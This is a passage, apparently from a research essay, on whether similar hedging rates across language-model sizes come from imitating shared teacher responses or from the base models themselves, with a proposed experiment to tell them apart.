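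The first explanation is probably wrong in its strict form, which holds that post-training selects the same conversational style at any size. Zhao and colleagues trained models of two sizes on the same pretraining text and with the same reward, and the models settled on different formats.

The shared responses also make many comparisons between model sizes ambiguous. If a developer trains models of five sizes to imitate the same teacher models, similar hedging rates show that small models can copy the teachers' hedging, but not whether each size would have developed it without a model to copy.

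Researchers could test this by training 8B and 70B base models on one teacher's responses and, separately, by reinforcement learning on each model's own replies, with the same reward model for both sizes. If the two sizes hedge equally often only after imitating the teacher, the shared responses are responsible. If they also do so after reinforcement learning, both base models were probably already capable of it. Repeating the experiment with a second teacher and a second reward model would show how much the training recipe affects hedging compared with size, and adding a 405B model would test whether that comparison holds across a wider range of sizes.
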